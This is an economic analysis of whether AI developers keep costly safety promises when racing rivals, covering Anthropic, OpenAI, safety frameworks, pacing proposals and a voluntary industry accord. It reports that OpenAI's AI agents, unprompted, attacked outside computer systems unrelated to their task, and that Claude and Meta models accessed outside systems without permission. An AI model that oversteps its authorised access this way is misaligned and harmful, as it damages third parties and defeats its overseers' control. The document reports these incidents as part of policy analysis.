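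A developer that wrongly believes in a winner-take-all prize will at first make the same choices as one that is right. Suppose its leaders see a 30% chance that the first developer to reach transformative AI will gain $10 trillion more than anyone else, and otherwise expect no gap. The expected gap is then $3 trillion, so they cut corners to improve their odds of being first. If the real gap is $200bn, cutting corners costs them $25bn in lost rent, net of savings, while the improvement in their odds is worth less than $5bn. They would lose trust within a year, but might not discover their mistake about the prize until someone reached transformative AI.

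Leaders can estimate the gap correctly and still be wrong about whether their rents will continue after AGI arrives. If the gap is $700bn, a developer that expects its rents to continue should be careful, while one that expects them to end should cut corners on safety.

One company's mistaken belief in a decisive prize can also change how others behave. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that expectations about competitors may encourage developers to deploy earlier and evaluate less, although competition does not always reduce safety. A leader who doubts the prize exists may still hurry for fear of losing customers to rivals who seem to believe in it.

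Customers who think a developer is planning for one final victory also have less reason to believe its promises and may stop paying extra for them. Klein and Leffler's last-sale problem can therefore arise even when the sale isn't the last, as long as customers think the company's leaders expect it to be. The developer could then lose its rent, and with it the reason to keep its promises, before it had broken any.

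Evidence of lasting competition might correct the winner-take-all belief, but only slowly, because someone can accept that evidence and still expect everything to change at AGI. According to the OECD, the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, though it still calls the market highly oligopolistic. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* finds from app-store data that major launches between 2023 and 2025 tended to coincide with growth in the whole market for AI assistants, with little sign that the leading products took users from each other.

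In the earlier example, even the strongest evidence of lasting competition left about an 11% chance of a winner-take-all race. If the gap in such a race would be $10 trillion, that chance is worth about $1.1 trillion. This is slightly more than the break-even gap of $1.056 trillion, so leaders could update correctly on the evidence and still cut corners.

It may therefore be easier to change the payoffs than to change leaders' beliefs. If the leaders in the example had made a binding promise to give up two-thirds of any such gain, they would value the gap at $1 trillion and do slightly better by being careful, as long as they placed no value on what they gave away. Without the promise, a penalty of about $51bn for a proven breach, due a year later, would have the same effect. Leaders who think the prize is small should expect to give up little by making the promise, so a refusal would suggest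 that they still hope to win outright.

Companies could also agree on common safety standards. Kranton points to industry associations that set quality standards, punish members who break them and sometimes limit entry. An AI association might likewise protect the rewards for care and give each member some assurance about what the others were doing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is prepared to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

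But restrictions on competition can serve the companies as well as the public. Doctorow suspects that developers' warnings about superintelligence could help them win permission to stop competing with one another, which antitrust law forbids. A shared testing standard would be less of a concern than an agreement on prices or release dates. Several leading developers have already voluntarily adopted some of the same safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence that such measures work in the long term.

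## What have developers done when speed and a safety reputation conflicted?

If developers care more about winning a decisive prize than about their reputations, we would expect them to weaken their safety promises when rivals gain on them, starting with the promises that slow them down. If they care more about reputation, we would expect them to make visible sacrifices to keep their promises, and any developer that breaks its promises to lose customers, staff or contracts.

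Some conduct would fit both views. A developer that wants the prize can still keep a promise that costs only money, because a few hundred million dollars is small compared with a prize of trillions. If a developer breaks a promise and keeps its customers, its reputational rent was probably small, whatever its leaders believe about a prize. The best test is whether a developer keeps a promise that would slow it down while a close rival kept going.

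### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's contracts with the Department of War ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused, and in early March Hegseth formally declared its products a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered their removal within 180 days.

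In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. According to 9to5Mac, Anthropic's rival OpenAI signed a contract with the department on the day the deadline expired and claimed to have secured the safeguards Anthropic had wanted.

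Anthropic sued, and its executives described the damage in court filings. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their estimates:

| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150m a year |
| Public-sector business at risk if defence contractors left too | More than $500m a year |
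| One partner's switch to a rival model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100m in expected revenue |
| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | About $180m |
| Possible effect on all of Anthropic's 2026 revenue | "Multiple billions of dollars" |

More than 100 business customers also asked what dealing with Anthropic might mean for them, and one financial technology company halved a $10m contract. Anthropic had reason to stress these losses because it was asking a court to prevent such losses, but several involved specific deals and had already happened.

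Particle News reports that the company's annualised revenue still rose from roughly $14bn in February to $47bn by the time it confidentially filed to go public in June. At that pace, the $150m a year in lost defence contracts equalled about half a day's growth in annualised revenue.

The basic condition, δR ≥ c, gives a rough idea of how much trust had to be worth for the refusal to make commercial sense. If keeping the promise cost Anthropic $500m a year and the discount factor is 0.9, trust had to be worth at least $556m a year, or a little over 1% of revenue at the June rate. If the true cost was $3bn a year, trust had to be worth about 7% of revenue, which is much harder to argue.

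Consumers rewarded Anthropic for a while. According to Sensor Tower app-tracking data in Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026), Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February, the day OpenAI announced its deal, as on the day before. US downloads of Claude rose by 37% on 27 February and another 51% the next day, and its revenue from in-app purchases rose by 28% and 25%. Claude became the most downloaded app in the country, although Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) cautioned that the long-term effect on the business was unclear.

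The reaction was small compared with ChatGPT's size. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's, and ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily users in the US than a week earlier. Worldwide, its daily users rose by 3% on the Monday after the deal. 9to5Mac describes Claude's time at the top as brief.

Claude was also becoming more popular before the dispute came to a head. It ranked 124th in Apple's US store on 28 January and had climbed about 100 places by 22 February, although the last twenty places are the hardest to gain. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude's free users had grown by more than 60% since the start of the year, a period that includes almost two months before the refusal. Doctorow attributes the spring's switching from OpenAI to a major update by Anthropic, and does not mention the Pentagon. Both causes probably contributed, but these figures cannot separate their effects.

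A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse expects the court to agree.

Anthropic accepted a real cost to keep its word, as the reputation view predicts. But the promise concerned what customers may do with a model, so Anthropic could keep it without delaying any model. In the race condition, refusing raised c but left Δ close to zero, unless the government's hostility later deprived the company of data centres or chips. A developer that expected a $10 trillion prize could therefore have made the same choice.

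### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

A second decision came closer to slowing Anthropic down. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it generally, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. On 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced the general release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

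The restriction lasted about two months. When Fable 5 came out, it led OpenAI's best model on Epoch AI's index by roughly three weeks of progress. If Anthropic could have sold a comparable model in April, it gave up more time in first place than its lead in June. A developer that thought every week of commercial leadership might be decisive would avoid giving up that much time.

The sacrifice was smaller than it looks. A company that restricts a model's release can still use the model in its own research, so the wait need not have slowed Anthropic's progress towards transformative AI. Particle News reports that demand was already straining Anthropic's supply of computing power, and a company that cannot serve all its customers loses less by withholding another product. Rivals were also far enough behind in exploiting software flaws that Anthropic could wait two months and keep its lead. Epoch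 AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in this skill, though it found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear.

Withholding the model may also have been good advertising, since it signaled to banks and software companies that Anthropic had something unusually powerful. That would not make the precaution insincere, but it does mean that safety and commercial interest conflicted less than they would have if OpenAI had been a few weeks from releasing an equally capable model with no restrictions.

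### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers set out their most demanding promises in safety frameworks, the policies that specify which safeguards a model must have at each level of dangerous capability. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI said it would first confirm that the rival's release had really changed the risks, and would announce any adjustment publicly. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. It reasoned that strict safeguards on its own model prevent less harm once a dangerous system is available elsewhere. This argument is coherent, but every developer can make it about every other. If each may weaken its safeguards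 to slightly above those of the least careful competitor, that competitor has a great deal of influence over them all.

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. It dropped that promise in the third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now has separate lists of the measures Anthropic will take whatever other developers do and the measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

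Anthropic's stated reason was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead so fast. According to TIME, the company would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, which is when it would have the least to lose by waiting.

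The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, probably by coincidence, since such a policy takes months to revise. But within one week Anthropic gave up a promise that might have made it lose the race and kept one that cost it government revenue, which is roughly what the winner-take-all argument predicts.

A more favourable reading is that OpenAI and Anthropic, like Rotemberg and Saloner's firms in a boom, settled for less by making weaker promises that they could expect to keep. A developer that no longer intends to keep a promise treats its customers better by saying so openly than by waiting until it breaks the promise. Whichever reading is right, both companies gave their rivals' behaviour as the reason for the change.

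Weakening the policy did not visibly hurt Anthropic's business, and its revenue more than tripled by June. Few customers read safety frameworks, and much more prominent coverage that same week portrayed Anthropic as the company that had stood up to the Pentagon.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked outside computer systems that were unrelated to their task, without being asked to. This is known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face is a company that hosts many of the world's open-weight models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called the economic damage minimal but argued that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

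*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models broke into other organisations' systems. If the report is right, this is the clearest known case of a developer putting speed before a precaution and then suffering the consequences in public. On the reputation view, the episode should have harmed OpenAI.

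The available figures show no sign of a loss. On the day of that report, OpenAI announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that its products had 1.2 billion weekly users. ChatGPT alone had passed 800 million a year earlier, though the two numbers are not directly comparable. Basu adds that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30bn from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The company may still have lost individual contracts without announcing it, or it might have grown faster without the incident.

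OpenAI's main competitor had a worse quarter, which Mowshowitz blames largely on the relative quality of the two companies' models. The quarter included the aftermath of the incident, which gave customers a reason to doubt OpenAI's care, but the quality of its products seems to have mattered more to them.

The incident was a weak test of reputation for two reasons. First, the agents attacked outsiders, so OpenAI's customers had little to fear for themselves. Second, customers who wanted a more careful supplier had trouble finding one, and when all the leading developers have had similar failures, none of them loses much to the others. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without permission, and that Meta had also disclosed an incident.

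OpenAI did make one sacrifice that its chief executive, Sam Altman, linked to safety. According to Basu, Altman postponed the company's public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But private investors were apparently willing to supply tens of billions of dollars, so OpenAI could afford to wait. It had also just had a public failure, which gave it other reasons to avoid the scrutiny that a share sale brings.

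### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

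The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Nobody outside the company can yet tell whose account is right. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and an employee can mishandle them with good intentions. Either way, the remaining staff may become more cautious about what they tell evaluators. If so, the public will learn of lapses later, which weakens the incentive to be careful.

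A company can thus protect its reputation by being careful or by controlling what outsiders learn, and controlling information may be easier. But it is also risky, since OpenAI's dismissals became news around the world. It is too early to tell whether they have discouraged people from joining OpenAI.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. When a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. He claims that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them. He adds that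 customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

If this is right, recruiting is an important way for a developer to benefit from a safety reputation, since a few exceptional researchers may be worth more to it than a large contract.

But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He gives no figures and does not name a practice that a rival adopted for this reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but notes that Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, so applicants have a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not those practices mattered to them. The company that lost the applicant then overestimates how much recruits care about safety.

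Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore racing on both safety and capabilities, and drawing its rivals into both races. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still have some influence, so the race to the top does not require Anthropic to lead. And if even the best current safety practices are far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, improving them does little to make up for reaching superintelligence sooner.

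A successful race to the top would also weaken the incentive behind it. A safety practice helps Anthropic recruit only while its competitors lack it. Once they copy it, Anthropic has to find another, and the search should stop at the first one that takes more time than the extra recruits are worth.

Amodei writes, as evidence of good faith, that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In February, he said that the company had forgone several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That decision cost Anthropic money, but it also furthered the company's longstanding policy goal of denying China advanced AI. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's wider record that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that circumstances have sometimes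 forced its decisions.

### Pacing alone and pacing together

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capability so that safety work could keep up. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly agents could behave. He proposed that each developer give outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

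Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. The commitment costs money and reduces secrecy but need not slow the company down. Only the second and third steps would limit its speed, and it did not promise to take those alone. That matches Mowshowitz's reading of its investor filing. Anthropic also bought $5bn of short-term computing power, possibly to serve customers, in the same quarter that Amodei called for a slowdown.

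One argument for this position is that a company that slows down alone gives up its place while others continue. In Gan's model, slowing down alone achieves only about a quarter of the safety gain of a rule that applies to every company. Amodei also argues that stopping development entirely is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

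Karpf, a critic of the technology industry's manifestos, doubts that even embedded evaluators will achieve much. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was then ahead of its rivals, and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks tolerate supervisors because the government requires them to. Without government compulsion, he thinks the better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron. He also expects evaluators to eventually apply for jobs at the company they evaluate, because its staff earn several times as much.

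METR's work at Anthropic gives some support to both sides. METR published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, including that the company's August risk report understated how much its research had accelerated. The arrangement made lapses easier to detect, but Anthropic controlled how much the public learned by deciding which of its evidence METR could publish.

Two weeks after Amodei's first essay, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with the heads or senior executives of the chipmaker Nvidia and five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Mascellino describes four layers of control in it. Developers should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The companies also agreed to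 meet regularly to set standards.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, and none of these terms limits how fast a company may develop more capable models. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", according to Basu. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

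The Accord is incomplete as a way of making reputation work. Its auditors report to the board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish their findings, so customers may never hear of a failed audit. An earlier arrangement was even less visible. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the leading companies had agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, and that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. If the public cannot see the rules, a developer's compliance with them cannot affect its public reputation.

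In November Amodei asked for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader pacing of frontier AI development. He also described voluntary first steps that Anthropic had taken towards these and hoped to formalise. That month the company regained first place on Artificial Analysis's index with Claude Fable 5.2.

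### Cheap promises and costly ones

Across these cases, developers have mostly kept promises that cost money and weakened those that could have made them lose the lead. Anthropic turned down government revenue, restricted a model for two months while it was well ahead in the relevant skill, and gave evaluators access. But it withdrew its promise to pause. OpenAI made its safeguards depend partly on its rivals' safeguards and, if the New York Times is right, overrode its own staff's warnings.

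The pattern fits the race condition with a substantial ΔV, but the evidence is limited. Most of the detailed cases come from one company, whose founders hold unusual views about AI and control most of its votes. They may have refused the Pentagon because they thought its terms were wrong, without considering whether refusing would earn trust. Outsiders also see only the decisions that become public, so these cases would not include a developer that quietly added or cut a month of testing.

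Demand is an equally poor measure of a safety reputation's commercial value. Claude gained users after the refusal, and OpenAI gained users in the year of the incident, but both companies' models were also improving. Isolating the effect of reputation would require two developers with similar models and prices, one of which had suffered a serious and clearly avoidable failure that harmed its own customers. That has not happened yet. The best available measure is the behaviour of American app users over a few days in February and March. It shows that some people will switch over a question of principle when switching is free and the alternative is good. But those users were angry about military contracts, which are much easier to understand than a skipped safety test.

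Business customers matter more to Anthropic's revenue than consumers do, and some of them pulled back during the Pentagon dispute. The financial institutions that suspended talks feared being associated with a company the government had blacklisted; they did not object to Anthropic's caution. Anthropic's visible restraint damaged its standing as a reliable supplier, even as it improved its standing with consumers.

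### Why ask for common rules?

Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, according to Karpf. If a common slowdown leaves each company's odds of winning unchanged, as it does in Gan's model, it makes sense for developers to race hard while asking for a rule to slow everyone down, even though this may look hypocritical. Amodei makes nearly the same point when he writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

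Doctorow suspects a simpler motive. He compares developers to railway companies that finish a line only to find a rival opening a faster one beside it. A company whose model costs $10bn to develop and earns $1bn a month after running costs would lose $4bn if a better model replaced it after six months. If every company slowed down and the model lasted a year, the company would make $2bn. Antitrust law would forbid companies from agreeing to slow down unless the government made an exception.

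Both motives could be present, and the details of a proposal are better evidence of them than the call for common rules, which is consistent with either. A company mainly interested in protecting its profits would want rules that shielded it from lawsuits and kept newcomers out. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, Amodei argued that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed, and that companies that complied with it should remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Those terms would expose Anthropic to costs it could have tried to avoid, which counts against Karpf's charge that its proposals all serve its own interests. But Anthropic already has auditing and evaluators, which its smaller competitors would have to start paying for.

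The refusal to slow down alone reveals more about how developers value a safety reputation than the request to slow down together. If customers, recruits and governments rewarded restraint enough, a developer could slow down, advertise it and come out ahead without a law forcing its rivals to do the same. Anthropic has built more of its brand on safety than any other frontier developer, so it should have the most to gain from trying this. Its leaders evidently expect the trust they would gain to be worth less than the competitive position they would lose. They could think so because they expect AGI to be winner-take-all, or only because customers leave a company whose models fall a few months behind, as some left Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026.
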